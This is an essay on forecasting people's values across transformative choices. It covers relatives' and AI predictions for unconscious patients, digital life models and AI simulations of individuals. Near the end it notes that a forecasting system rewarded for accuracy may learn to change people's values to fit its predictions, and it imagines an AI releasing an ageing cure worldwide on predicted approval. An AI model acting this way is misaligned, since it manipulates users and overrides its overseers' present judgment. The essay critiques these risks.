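When a patient has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients and their relatives or other stand-ins separately answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The stand-ins' answers matched the patients' 68% of the time. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, cite this review but say that fewer than 70% of stand-ins predict accurately, which treats a share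 of answers as a share of people. Prince and colleagues say that relatives get the patient's preferences wrong in a third to a half of cases. The review's 32% error rate is close to the lower end of that range, and the higher end presumably comes from particular studies with worse results.

Even 68% is less impressive than it sounds, because tossing a coin would get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. The relatives were also predicting only what the patient would say now. To predict what she will want later, they have to allow for her changing her mind. Suppose the choice is simply to accept or refuse a treatment, 70% of patients keep their preference, and relatives are equally accurate about patients who will change their minds and patients who won't. A relative's guess about today's wish will match the later wish if the guess is right and the patient doesn't change her mind, or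 if the guess is wrong and she does:

0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.57

The true figure may be higher, since patients with strong views are probably both easier to predict and less likely to change their minds. But knowing someone well doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what they will want. Researchers have proposed AI predictors trained on a patient's writing as an alternative. As Starke and Jox point out, nobody can check afterwards whether an end-of-life decision was what the patient would have wanted, so a relative's mistakes and a machine's would be equally hard to correct.

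### When people rate life with a disability

People who live with a serious illness or disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 kidney dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld computers for a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy group, although healthy people had expected dialysis to make patients much less happy.

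Such a gap can have several explanations. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs. His sister expects him to rate his life 3 out of 10 two years later, but he rates it 7. She may have been wrong, perhaps because she pictured the wheelchair and forgot that he would still have his friends, his work and his meals. Or his values may have changed, so that he now cares less about running and more about chess. Or he may be using the scale differently, so that a 7, which used to mean a good life compared with most people's, now means a good life for someone who can't walk.

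Researchers can partly separate these explanations. To check for a shift in how he uses the scale, they can ask him, before and after the accident, to rate the same short description of a stranger's life. If that rating rises from 5 to 7, about two points of his rating of his own life may come from the shift. To check for a change in values, they can ask what matters most to him, or how many years of life he would give up to walk again. If neither his values nor his use of the scale has changed, his sister probably misjudged what his life would be like.

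Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) studied colostomies, in which surgeons redirect the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Because the former patients had lived with one themselves, this result makes it harder to attribute all such differences in ratings to outsiders' ignorance. Elster's test is whether a preference survives when circumstances change back, and by that test the current patients' higher ratings look more like adjustment than discovery. But the former patients may have misremembered how they had felt.

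Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) argues that people probably underestimate how bad mental illness and chronic pain are, because both are hard to imagine and people don't get used to them as they do to many other conditions. A forecaster who corrected outsiders' ratings of life with an illness by raising all of them would therefore probably make the ratings for these two conditions less accurate.

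The possibility that values have changed also causes trouble for experiments. In *Transformative Treatments* (2018), Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy argue that if a treatment changes the people who evaluate it, the usual reading of a randomised trial breaks down. Suppose researchers give a treatment to a random half of their volunteers. A year later the treated volunteers rate their lives 7 on average and the untreated ones 6, so the treatment seems to have made people's lives better by 1. But suppose it also changed what the treated volunteers value, and that by their old values they would have rated their new lives only 4. Then

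7 − 6 = (4 − 6) + (7 − 4)

By the standards participants had when they signed up, the treatment made their lives worse by 2 points. The change in their values then added 3, but the trial shows only the net gain of 1. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but the treatment left them judging their lives by different standards. Paul and Healy argue that the trial's results cannot reveal this. They think the problem is widespread, especially with life events that researchers can't assign at random.

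This is a strong objection to using such a trial to decide whether the treatment is good for people, but the next volunteer can still use the trial to forecast that she will rate her life about 7 afterwards. Researchers could also try to estimate the missing 4 by asking untreated volunteers, who still have roughly the old values, to rate detailed accounts of treated people's lives. Paul would presumably reply that the untreated volunteers don't know what those lives are like.

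### Whole populations

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested how well AI language models predict changes in a whole country's views. The data came from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. In one test, a model received figures up to 2010 for 16 questions, on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and trust in other people, and predicted the answers for 2024. Its average error was about 6 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a forecast that nothing would change. It got the direction right for 14 of the 15 questions on which opinion moved, but it often predicted too small a change. For instance, it predicted that support for legal abortion for any reason would rise from 44% to 46%, but support rose to 60%.

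This test was easier than it looks, because the model was trained on text written up to September 2021, which may already have included reports of much of the change it was supposed to predict.

Ghenis's other test avoided this problem because OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, predicted results from a 2024 survey. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024 and gave a 90% chance that the figure would be between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was about 55%, so the prediction was about 14 points too high, twice the error from repeating the 2021 figure.

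The survey moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones over this period, and people may be more candid online, so part of the fall may not be a real change of opinion. A single survey may also be an outlier. But a forecast that follows a trend will always miss the point where it turns, and the model's narrow range shows that it assigned almost no probability to a turn. Newer models than GPT-4o may do better.

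Forecasts of public opinion also don't quite predict people's later judgments, because each survey questions different people. If ten elderly opponents of same-sex relationships in a village of a hundred die and ten young supporters move in, support rises by ten points without anyone changing their mind. Such turnover probably explains part of the long rise in support, but it can't explain the recent fall, which was between 7 and 10 points in every age group within three years.

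Models have done better at predicting people's immediate responses. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. These experiments measured how groups reacted to a message or a question, not what anyone thought after living with the consequences of a choice.

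### What would test the strong claim

Forecasters are best at predicting the average later judgments of groups that have been through the same thing before. They can say roughly how happy new parents will be in five years and how many will have regrets. For individuals, they do fairly well at predicting traits that tend to persist, such as a person's usual mood and, to a lesser extent, her personality. There is much less evidence about whether anyone can predict how a particular person's values will change, or whether she will be one of the few who regret a choice.

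The accuracy of forecasts about regret is easy to overrate. If 12% of parents come to regret having children, a forecaster who tells every prospective parent that they won't regret it will be right 88% of the time without knowing anything about them. A forecaster shows skill by identifying the people who will regret it. Suppose she picks the 100 of 1,000 prospective parents she thinks are most likely to. If she had picked at random, about 12 of them would regret it, so if 40 do, she knows something about individuals.

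A study could directly test Paul's view that transformative choices are special. Researchers would recruit several thousand people who are trying for a first child and record their values, personalities and circumstances. Each participant, a friend of theirs who already has children, and a statistical model built from earlier parents' records would predict the participant's later feelings, values and verdict on having a child. The researchers would seal the predictions and question the participants again five years later. Participants would also rate descriptions of strangers' lives, so that the researchers could check whether their use of the rating scale had shifted. The same forecasters would also predict the results of ordinary decisions, such as changing employers within the same line of work. Paul's view would gain support if people predicted the ordinary decisions well and parenthood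 badly.

If any of the forecasters could identify in advance which parents would change their values or regret their choice, that would disprove the claim that nobody can know such things beforehand, at least for parenthood. If they all failed, that would prove less, because a better forecaster might still succeed. Drug trials could give quicker results. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that transformative experiences are hard to produce on demand, but that researchers have recorded them in volunteers who took psychedelic drugs in a laboratory. Researchers can also assign the drug at random, which they can't do with parenthood.

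These predictions all rely on people who have already made the same choice. To test whether anyone can forecast judgments of something entirely new, researchers could build a model from studies of marriage, emigration, illness and bereavement, with no data on having children, and see how well it predicts what new parents will say. Today's language models would be poor candidates for this test because they have already been trained on a great deal of writing by parents.

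## Whether an AI model can predict what the person cannot

Two papers disagree about whether AI could help someone facing a transformative choice. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a simulation of a particular person could guide her better than surveys, friends or her own imagination. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) argues that even an AI system working under ideal conditions would leave her unable to choose rationally. Nobody has built the simulation that the first paper describes, so the dispute is mostly about what its forecasts could achieve if it worked.

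### Digital life models

A digital life model would have three parts. The first simulates the person's mind. It is trained on data such as interviews, messages and past decisions, and it answers questions as she would. The second models her world by combining general knowledge, such as how people's values tend to shift after a first child, with her own circumstances, such as her partner, savings and the jobs she could realistically get. The third runs the other two together hundreds of times. In each run, simulated events change the simulated person, and her actions change her simulated surroundings.

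Suppose a woman is wondering whether to leave her office job and train as a nurse. In one simulation she qualifies, loves the wards and loses touch with her old colleagues. In another she hurts her back in the second year and returns to office work. The system would group similar lives and give her a rough probability for each group. It would also write an account of each life in the voice of her future self, who judges that life by the values she holds by then.

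Register and colleagues compare these probabilities to a weather forecast. A 70% chance of rain can be a good forecast even if the day stays dry, because we judge a forecaster by how often it rains on the days she gives that figure. The comparison is fair, but the makers of a digital life model would have to wait years to find out how each life went, whereas a weather forecaster can check her record every evening.

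The design is meant to solve problems with the usual sources of advice. Averages may not apply to this particular woman, so the model uses data about her. Surveys and friends describe other people's lives from the outside, but Paul thinks someone choosing authentically needs some grasp of what the new life would be like for them. The first-person accounts are supposed to provide a little of that. Register and colleagues accept that a simulated future self is not a real one, and claim only that its help might make choices more authentic.

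The remaining problem, which Paul's lobotomy example raises, is that a correct forecast that a person will later approve of a change may give her no reason to choose it. Register and colleagues contrast someone who foresees that she would come to approve of life in a cult with a patient with treatment-resistant depression who is considering a carefully controlled psychedelic session. They think each should ask whether she can recognise the new values as a legitimate development of who she already is. Vivid accounts from possible future selves would help her answer.

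This is the weakest part of the proposal. Register and colleagues cite research suggesting that vividly imagining a future self makes people feel closer to it, and so makes it easier for them to endorse its values. But then the story meant to help her test whether she endorses the new values may also lead her to endorse them, and a cult recruiter could use such a story for that purpose.

Register and colleagues admit that AI models may be unable to learn how people's values change. Small early differences can make similar lives diverge, and no plausible amount of personal data would reveal who will develop schizophrenia in adulthood or have a religious awakening. Choosing a partner is especially hard to forecast because the result depends on two people. Register and colleagues would start with careers and education, and they focus on common choices because researchers have many past cases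 to learn from. Their proposal therefore offers little help with unprecedented choices, such as whether to take a treatment that halts ageing.

### Villiger's dilemma

Villiger assumes that an AI system will draw the right conclusions whenever it has the relevant data, but argues that these data do not exist for transformative choices. Courts can use AI to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend because records show which earlier prisoners did, and the probability means the same to everyone. To predict how much a woman will value parenthood, a system would need data on how much other people valued it, measured on a scale that also applies to her.

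As with Pettigrew's present and future selves, converting one person's numbers into another's requires two fixed points. Suppose a father rates a year of illness 20, a year abroad 70 and parenthood 80. A woman who is considering having a child rates the illness 3 and the year abroad 8. If we knew that the illness was exactly as bad for both of them, and the year abroad exactly as good, then ten of his points would equal one of hers, and his 80 for parenthood would become

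3 + (80 − 20)/10 = 9

Villiger thinks no such fixed points seem to exist. Researchers can instead ask parents how much they like being parents, with answers ranging from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". But the steps between answers may be unequal, two people may mean different things by the same answer, and liking something is only part of valuing it.

This makes it hard to predict how much better or worse parenthood would be for her. It matters less for predicting which life she will prefer, since each parent can compare the two lives on their own scale. Villiger considers predicting preferences directly, as a film service does from what people watch. He points out that people choose to have children without knowing whether it is the better option, so their choices don't reveal its value. A model could still learn from what they say ten years later.

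In his main argument, he imagines a system with access to the woman's diary, messages and viewing history. The system finds that she watches many baby videos. To predict from this how she would value parenthood, it needs a rule such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they value being parents". That rule comes from data about other people, so her own data only place her in a narrower reference class.

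The system could instead use a rule learned from her alone, for example that the more warmly she writes about an option beforehand, the more she values it afterwards. But this pattern comes from her holidays and jobs, and Villiger sees no reason to expect it to hold for an experience whose value is hidden from her. He concludes that the forecast must rest either on what other people valued about parenthood or on what she values about other things. He asks how anyone should choose if the two give different forecasts.

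None of this shows that the forecast would be wrong. A prediction based on similar people might be right nine times out of ten, and her habit of writing warmly about things she later enjoys might extend to children. If the two sources disagree, a forecaster can check which better predicted earlier parents' later judgments and trust that one more. The forecast does not draw on her own valuation of parenthood because she doesn't have one yet, but this is not a special defect, since weather forecasts are also made without observations of the day they predict.

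The dilemma is better understood as an argument about authenticity. If she acts on the forecast, she may be acting on values that are not hers. Villiger anticipates the reply that only accuracy matters. For the sake of argument, he grants that the predicted values are accurate, and even that AI could predict how her values will shift. She would still be alienated from the person who holds the new ones. Some people suggest she could get to know that person by chatting with a digital copy of herself that has been through simulated parenthood. Villiger doubts this would work better than talking to a real parent who used to be like her, and he is probably right, because that parent has actually had a child.

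Villiger's strongest argument, which does not depend on the dilemma, is that no amount of data can settle the weights in a formula like Pettigrew's. He holds that even with a perfect forecast, the person would still have to choose the weights, because they depend on what she ought to do.

Villiger gives good reasons to doubt that AI can make a transformative choice rational in the sense he and Paul have in mind. But his argument does not establish his further conclusion that AI cannot predict the value a transformative outcome will have for the chooser. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the chooser will say later but is not choosing for her. For example, an insurer estimating how many clients will regret an operation does not need the estimate to feel like the clients' own.

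### What the simulations have matched

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI can simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their lives, and the participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave language models different amounts of each person's data and had them predict answers the models had not seen, including answers to the General Social Survey. The participants took that survey again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

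| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column divides each figure by 79.5%. An earlier version of the study gave about 85% for the interviews, which other writers have quoted widely. Register and colleagues call this 85% accuracy, but as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, it is a share of the participants' own consistency, not a rate of agreement. Even a model given only someone's age, sex and similar facts scores 76% on this measure. The interviews do improve agreement, but only by 9 percentage points, and they did not help the models predict what people would do in experiments with real money at stake.

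*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulations built from more than 500 survey responses per person. The simulations matched 71.7% of answers, which was about 88% of the participants' own consistency, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. Results were weaker in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study in which simulations of individuals were only modestly more accurate than a language model given no information about them. The simulations' answers correlated with the real people's at an average of just 0.20.

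As with forecasts of regret, a model can match most answers without being able to tell people apart. Someone deciding whether to have a child wants to know how she differs from the average parent, so the correlation is more relevant to her than the share of answers matched.

Another reason these results are weak evidence about transformative choices is that the participants had presumably changed very little in two weeks, so the models were predicting answers that came from the same values as the interviews. Suppose a woman rates the importance of her career 9 out of 10 now and would rate it 5 after having a child. A simulation that reproduces her present values perfectly will predict 9 both times, which is correct in a two-week test but four points too high after she becomes a mother. Predicting the 5 would require information about how having a child changes people like her, which a more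 faithful copy of her present values would not provide.

Researchers have done little work on using AI to predict how an individual's values will change. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the evidence from Park and colleagues does not follow people as they change. According to *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), forecasting people's answers over long periods remains an unsolved problem. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) used language models to forecast how values shift, but only in groups, because privacy rules kept the researchers from following the same individuals. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and Yeoh (2026) did train a language model on records that follow individuals for years, but it forecasts the course of people's lives from sequences of events. A prospective parent who already knows she will have a child wants to know what she will think of being a parent.

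*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of test. Researchers surveyed the same Americans three times and had a language model predict how each person's view of the economy would change. They compared its predictions with the guess that nobody would change. They also replaced each person's description with that of someone else who had started out similarly confident. If the model predicts a person's change of mind just as well from someone else's description, knowing about that person has added nothing. Consumer confidence is very different from a person's deepest values, but the same comparisons would work for new parents.

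### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors have an urgent use for simulations of this kind, because relatives often guess wrongly what an unconscious patient would want. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use a survey of many people about hypothetical illnesses to estimate what a patient would choose, based on traits such as age and religion. Critics objected that a patient's care should not depend on what other people of her age and religion want. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends this version against its critics.

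Earp and colleagues point to an early prototype that predicted people's treatment preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy, about as well as relatives do or slightly better. It used other machine-learning methods, and its developers include Starke and Jox, who had criticised the original proposal. Earp and colleagues add that a predictor that could reach about 85% would be much better than most relatives. But the 85% comes from Park and colleagues' study, where it is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, so it isn't directly comparable with relatives' 68%, which is a plain rate of agreement. The plain rate for the study's interview-based simulations was about 69%, on different questions from those put to relatives.

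Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma much like Villiger's. Suppose a patient, Alice, wrote to a friend last month that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and on a machine. Her family should simply read that message, with its date and the surrounding conversation, because a model trained on all her messages would only strip that context away. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns learned from other people, and its answer will sound just as confident. Marchegiani would rather have AI search for the patient's own statements and show them word for word.

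Marchegiani accepts that a model might guess correctly without any relevant statements, though she doubts that its correlations would be reliable. Her deeper objection is that such a guess would not be grounded in the patient's own values. She also expects a model trained on years of messages to be less accurate than one given an interview directly, as in Park and colleagues' main tests. In the revised study, a model with further training matched 75.2% of answers, more than any model in those tests. But it was trained on other participants' self-reports and their answers to the same questions, not on years of one person's messages. Villiger says that learning from other people makes a forecast less one's own, but in this study it also made the forecast more accurate.

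Marchegiani describes another version of Alice, who for most of her life belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She often said so herself. Recently she told a close friend that she is losing her faith, but she still repeats the old view to her family. A model trained on all her messages will probably reproduce the old view because it appears more often. A search of the messages would also find her doubts, but neither method predicts where those doubts would have led, which a forecast of her later judgment would have to do.

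Earp and colleagues want their preference predictor to identify what the patient valued when she was last able to decide. They warn that if she recovers from an illness that transformed her, her opinion may no longer be good evidence of what she thought before. A digital life model, by contrast, is supposed to forecast the transformed patient's opinion. A preference predictor could therefore pass every test its designers have in mind without showing that anyone can predict what a person will value after her values change.

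They also want it to predict the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from the one she would have chosen. A woman terrified of needles, for example, might have refused a drip that she otherwise had every reason to want. This aim is medically sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to check, because a prediction could contradict the patient's own answer and still be right.

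Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, raise an objection to prediction that greater accuracy would not answer. When someone writes down in advance which treatments she will accept, she is making a decision, and doctors have reason to respect it because she made it. A prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided. They would therefore like developers to put at least as much effort into AI tools that help people record their wishes while they still can as into tools that predict those wishes. In transformative cases, though, written wishes may bind a person to values she no longer holds.

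### Forecasts that change their subject

A system that predicts what people want can become more accurate by learning more about them or by changing them until they fit the prediction. Villiger takes this point from a 2023 paper by Sharadin and illustrates it with Netflix. Suppose Netflix predicts that a viewer will love thrillers, but she finds the first few only mildly enjoyable. If it keeps recommending them, the prediction may come true even though it was wrong when made, because people tend to become fonder of things they see repeatedly.

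This effect has more scope when the forecast is about a life choice. Someone who hears that she would be happy as a police officer may join the police, adapt to the job as most people do, and report that she is happy. She might have said the same about conservation work if that had been the forecast. Register and colleagues recognise that people may conform to a forecast, and add that some will rebel against it just to assert their freedom. They want digital life models to present several possible lives and to remind users that much depends on their own actions.

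An experiment with AI versions of people's future selves suggests that such stories can move people whether or not they are accurate. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each torn between two options, such as law school and medical school. Most participants then talked for seven to ten minutes with a talking portrait of themselves, aged by 30 years and speaking in a copy of their own voice, that described how life had gone after one of the choices. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups:

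- 37 people thought the decision over in their usual way, without an avatar.
- 38 met a future self who had chosen option A.
- 39 met a future self who had chosen option B.
- 38 met both.
- 40 met both and also a future self who had chosen an option C, which the AI had invented from their goals and values.

Seven people who met only the option A self (18.4%) switched to A, compared with three of those without an avatar (8.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who met only the option B self, 15.4% switched to B, but the paper gives the comparison figure as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call both results marginally significant in the body of the paper, but write in its opening summary that a single avatar "significantly increased" shifts towards its option.

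The other results are stronger. Among people who met both future selves, 34.2% switched between A and B, compared with 10.8% of those without an avatar. Seeing both sides therefore changed some people's preferences, though not all in the same direction. In the group that met three future selves, 20% ended up preferring option C, while 2.7% of people without an avatar ended up preferring something other than A or B. Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this as AI expanding people's choices. It also shows that some people will readily adopt a life plan that a machine suggested a few minutes earlier.

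The researchers asked only what participants intended to do and did not check what they later did. The system wrote each avatar a life in which the choice had turned out well, so the avatars' stories were not forecasts, and nobody knows what these young people will think in 30 years. If invented success stories can change people's plans, similar stories from a digital life model could also change its users' plans, even when its forecasts are poor. Register and colleagues warn that fluent stories could make misleading forecasts more persuasive.

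A forecaster's record is hard to interpret when its forecasts can change the values they predict. Suppose a system tells 100 new law students that each has an 80% chance of being glad they chose law. Without the forecast 60 of them would have been glad, but hearing it leads another 20 to be glad, so the system appears perfectly accurate. Researchers could detect this by making the same forecast for another 100 similar students without telling them. If only 60 of those students are glad, the forecast was wrong for students who didn't hear it, and hearing it changed the first group. A company that trains a system on how often its forecasts come true, and always shows people the forecasts, may reward it for changing people's values instead of predicting them.

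## How the argument changes when an AI acts on the whole world

An AI system that could halt ageing for everyone might decide whether to do so by predicting its overseer's approval. It would only have to predict what the overseer would say about the treatment after living with the results, which it could do without imagining being ageless. It would therefore avoid some of the difficulties that Paul raised for a woman deciding whether to have her first child, but it would face others that she does not.

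### Which parts of Paul's argument carry over

Paul's argument starts from the claim that the woman cannot know what parenthood is like. The system does not need that knowledge to predict what new parents will say. Like the childless midwife, it could learn to make this prediction if it had enough new parents to learn from.

The AI doesn't face the problem of authenticity, because it is not choosing a life for itself. But the people whose lives it changes could still feel alienated. One of them might truthfully say that she is very happy and that nobody asked her. A better forecast would not answer her complaint, because she is objecting to the lack of permission.

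The demand for evidence does carry over. Paul's critics could point to millions of parents, but nobody has lived in a world without ageing. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* makes a similar contrast. Researchers have collected many accounts of losing a limb, but no human has ever had an IQ of 500, so we know as little about that as people knew about space travel before the first astronauts. In *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, Levin (2024) uses Paul's ideas to argue that an individual could not rationally, in the sense of prudently, accept agelessness. This leaves open whether anyone could predict how that individual would feel about it afterwards, but they would have no ageless people to consult.

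A person's moral judgments can be unstable even without a major change in their life. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. People changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Simple AI models also became less accurate at predicting their answers over time. Some of the changes were probably due to tiredness or inattention. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should ignore changes of that kind and follow those that reflect better judgment. A system predicting people's judgments a century ahead would have to make the same distinction before anyone had made those judgments.

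### A century without ageing

Suppose the overseer is 45, and the system has to predict what she would say at 145 about the treatment. It could study people who have lived past 100, people who recovered from an illness they had expected to kill them, and people who retired young with plenty of money. Each group resembles her future self in one respect, but all of them lived among people who were growing old. Her verdict may depend on what happens if nobody grows old. Her boss might never retire, governments might restrict births, and a dictator who is 60 today might still be healthy and in power when she is 145.

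There would also be less reason to trust forecasts of public opinion. A model trained on past surveys has learned from populations in which the young were always replacing the old, and the treatment would largely stop that. The system's own action would therefore make its past accuracy a worse guide to its future accuracy.

Researchers who want AI systems to keep up with changing values have the same shortage of data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to update a system as human morality evolves, but its experiments used simulated historical preferences because no preference data from future populations exist. Researchers can ask people today about technologies that don't exist yet, such as uploading a mind to a computer, but the answers are present judgments, however vividly the researchers describe the technology. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) warns that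 present-day findings may not hold in future contexts.

A woman who has a child changes her own values, but an AI that acts on the whole world would change other people's, and would do so only once. A forecaster who is right about 90% of 1,000 couples helps 900 of them and can study the other 100 to find out what she missed. If an AI is 90% sure that people will be glad of a world without ageing, it may be wrong about nearly everyone at the same time, and it cannot practise on another world first.

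Comparing the overseer's two possible futures brings a further complication. If the system holds the treatment back, she will almost certainly be dead long before 145. A system that considers only judgments made a century from now will therefore hear from her only if it releases the treatment. It would be fairer to compare what she would say at 85 in each case. Suppose the system somehow knows all of her ratings, out of 10:

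| | Release the treatment | Hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Today, at 45 | 4 | 6 |
| At 85, if the system released it | 9 | 2 |
| At 85, if the system held it back | 3 | 7 |

The system's forecasts are perfect, but they don't settle what it should do, because she will later approve of either choice. By her present values, it should hold the treatment back. If it compares how strongly she would later approve, it should release the treatment, because she would rate that choice 9 and the other 7. But that comparison works only if a woman who has never felt old uses the scale in the same way as a woman who has.

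After a worldwide release, few people could question the new consensus, either. New parents have childless friends, and researchers can compare people who have had a medical treatment with people who have not. If the overseer says at 145 that she was silly to be afraid, she may have discovered something or simply adjusted, and there would be few people left to compare her with. Some people might refuse the treatment, but they would live among the ageless and eventually die.

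Their deaths would make the treatment look more popular. Imagine that 200 of 1,000 adults refuse it, and that 85% of the 800 who accept are glad a century later. Leaving aside anyone born since, a poll would find 85% support. But if all the refusers had gone on objecting until they died, the share of the original 1,000 who ended up approving would be

0.85 × 800 / 1,000 = 68%

In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Russell Blackford argues that radically enhancing a large share of a country's citizens would change the standards by which the country later judges that decision. He finds it plausible that we can only act on our current values, but adds that those values include some openness to change. For an AI system, this would mean relying on its overseer's present judgment, which it can learn by asking her. She might well answer that she doesn't want her opinions to bind people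 in 2126.

### Governments that change their own judges

Governments already make choices that change how people will judge those choices. Thaler and Sunstein's test for a nudge, such as a reminder or a default option, is whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein says in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) that the test works well when people already know what they want. For example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills, but he forgets. His doctor sends him text reminders, and he is glad to get them.

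Mary's case is harder. Her health insurer enrols her automatically in a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If it had enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one instead. Sunstein accepts that the test gives no reason to prefer either plan, though it can still rule out a plan that she would end up disliking. To choose between plans she would like, he suggests asking directly about people's welfare, or looking at what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He also notes that a planner could pass the test by changing what people want, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

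The problem gets worse as the change gets larger. When the test gives no single answer about a life-changing experience, Paul and Sunstein think directly comparing people's welfare might sometimes settle the question, although it is unclear whether such different lives can be compared. Sunstein's other suggestion would not help with the treatment that halts ageing either, because none of the people choosing would know from experience how a century of treatment affects a marriage, even if they were well informed about the biology.

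It is not enough to require people's approval both before and after the change, as Pettigrew shows. He imagines someone who now values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting a child, this person would value the two lives at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes the test, yet they would end up in a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they value at 120. Similarly, people might want the treatment for ageing now, and a century later still prefer it to dying, while finding their lives duller with every decade.

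His own version of the test uses the weighted sum of selves. In another of his examples, a man values parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 once he was a parent. With weight *w* on his present self, parenthood is worth

8*w* + 128(1 − *w*) = 128 − 120*w*

and the child-free life is worth 12. At Pettigrew's weight of three-quarters, parenthood comes to 38, so he concludes that a government may nudge the man towards adopting. In fact parenthood wins unless *w* is above about 0.97. The present self could have nearly all the weight and still lose, because the later self is so enthusiastic. A planner who is confident of producing very enthusiastic people could justify almost anything this way. Pettigrew also acknowledges that many people have never settled how much weight to give their future selves, so a planner may have nothing to find out.

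Nudges also leave people free to refuse. Mary can switch to another plan, and the man can ignore the government's leaflets on adoption. Someone who turned down the treatment would go on ageing, but she could not avoid living in a society where almost nobody else aged. The case for releasing the treatment therefore has to be stronger than the case for a nudge, even if the forecasts of approval are equally good.

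People without government power also face this problem when they try to do good on a large scale. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, discuss effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good possible. An effective altruist might campaign for open borders, and Sebo and Paul argue that such a change can transform a whole society in ways its members cannot easily foresee. Counting only present preferences would make her reasoning simpler but less impartial than she wants it to be. If she gives equal weight to the preferences people will have afterwards, she may have to act on values she finds alien.

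Sebo and Paul describe what can go wrong on each side without settling the matter. A cautious altruist may limit society's goals to those she can already imagine and endorse, while an adventurous one may pursue outcomes she can neither imagine nor endorse. They add that she will always be partly ignorant, because she will live through only one of the possible futures. The same would be true of an AI system. If it released the treatment, it could later ask the ageless overseer what she thought, but it could never ask the person she would have become if she had grown old.

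Sebo and Paul warn that a small trial of a new life may not teach people much unless it also changes their preferences. That is a fair warning, but a trial can change people's minds without taking away their ability to say no.

### What happened in Stockholm

In January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers to cross into and out of the city centre at busy times. The trial ran for seven months, the city switched the charge off, and residents voted in September on whether to bring it back. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, brought together six surveys that asked people how they would vote. Leaving out those who didn't know, support went as follows:

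| Survey | Support for the charge |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| 2007, after the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

This is a mild shift of opinion about a road charge, with precedents elsewhere, and very far from a transformative experience. Each survey also sampled different people, so the results don't track how any individual's opinion changed. But they do measure opinion before and after a policy that many people strongly opposed.

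A forecaster who relied on the 2005 survey would have expected the charge to lose the referendum badly, but 53% voted to keep it. A survey taken during the trial would have been a much better guide. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that the last poll of the trial, at 54%, came very close to the result. Even before the trial, someone who had studied other places could have predicted the result well. Eliasson cites the same pattern in London and Norway, where attitudes became more positive after charging started. But all these places went ahead with charging. Edinburgh voted before trying its proposed charge and rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, so nobody knows whether its residents would have come to support it.

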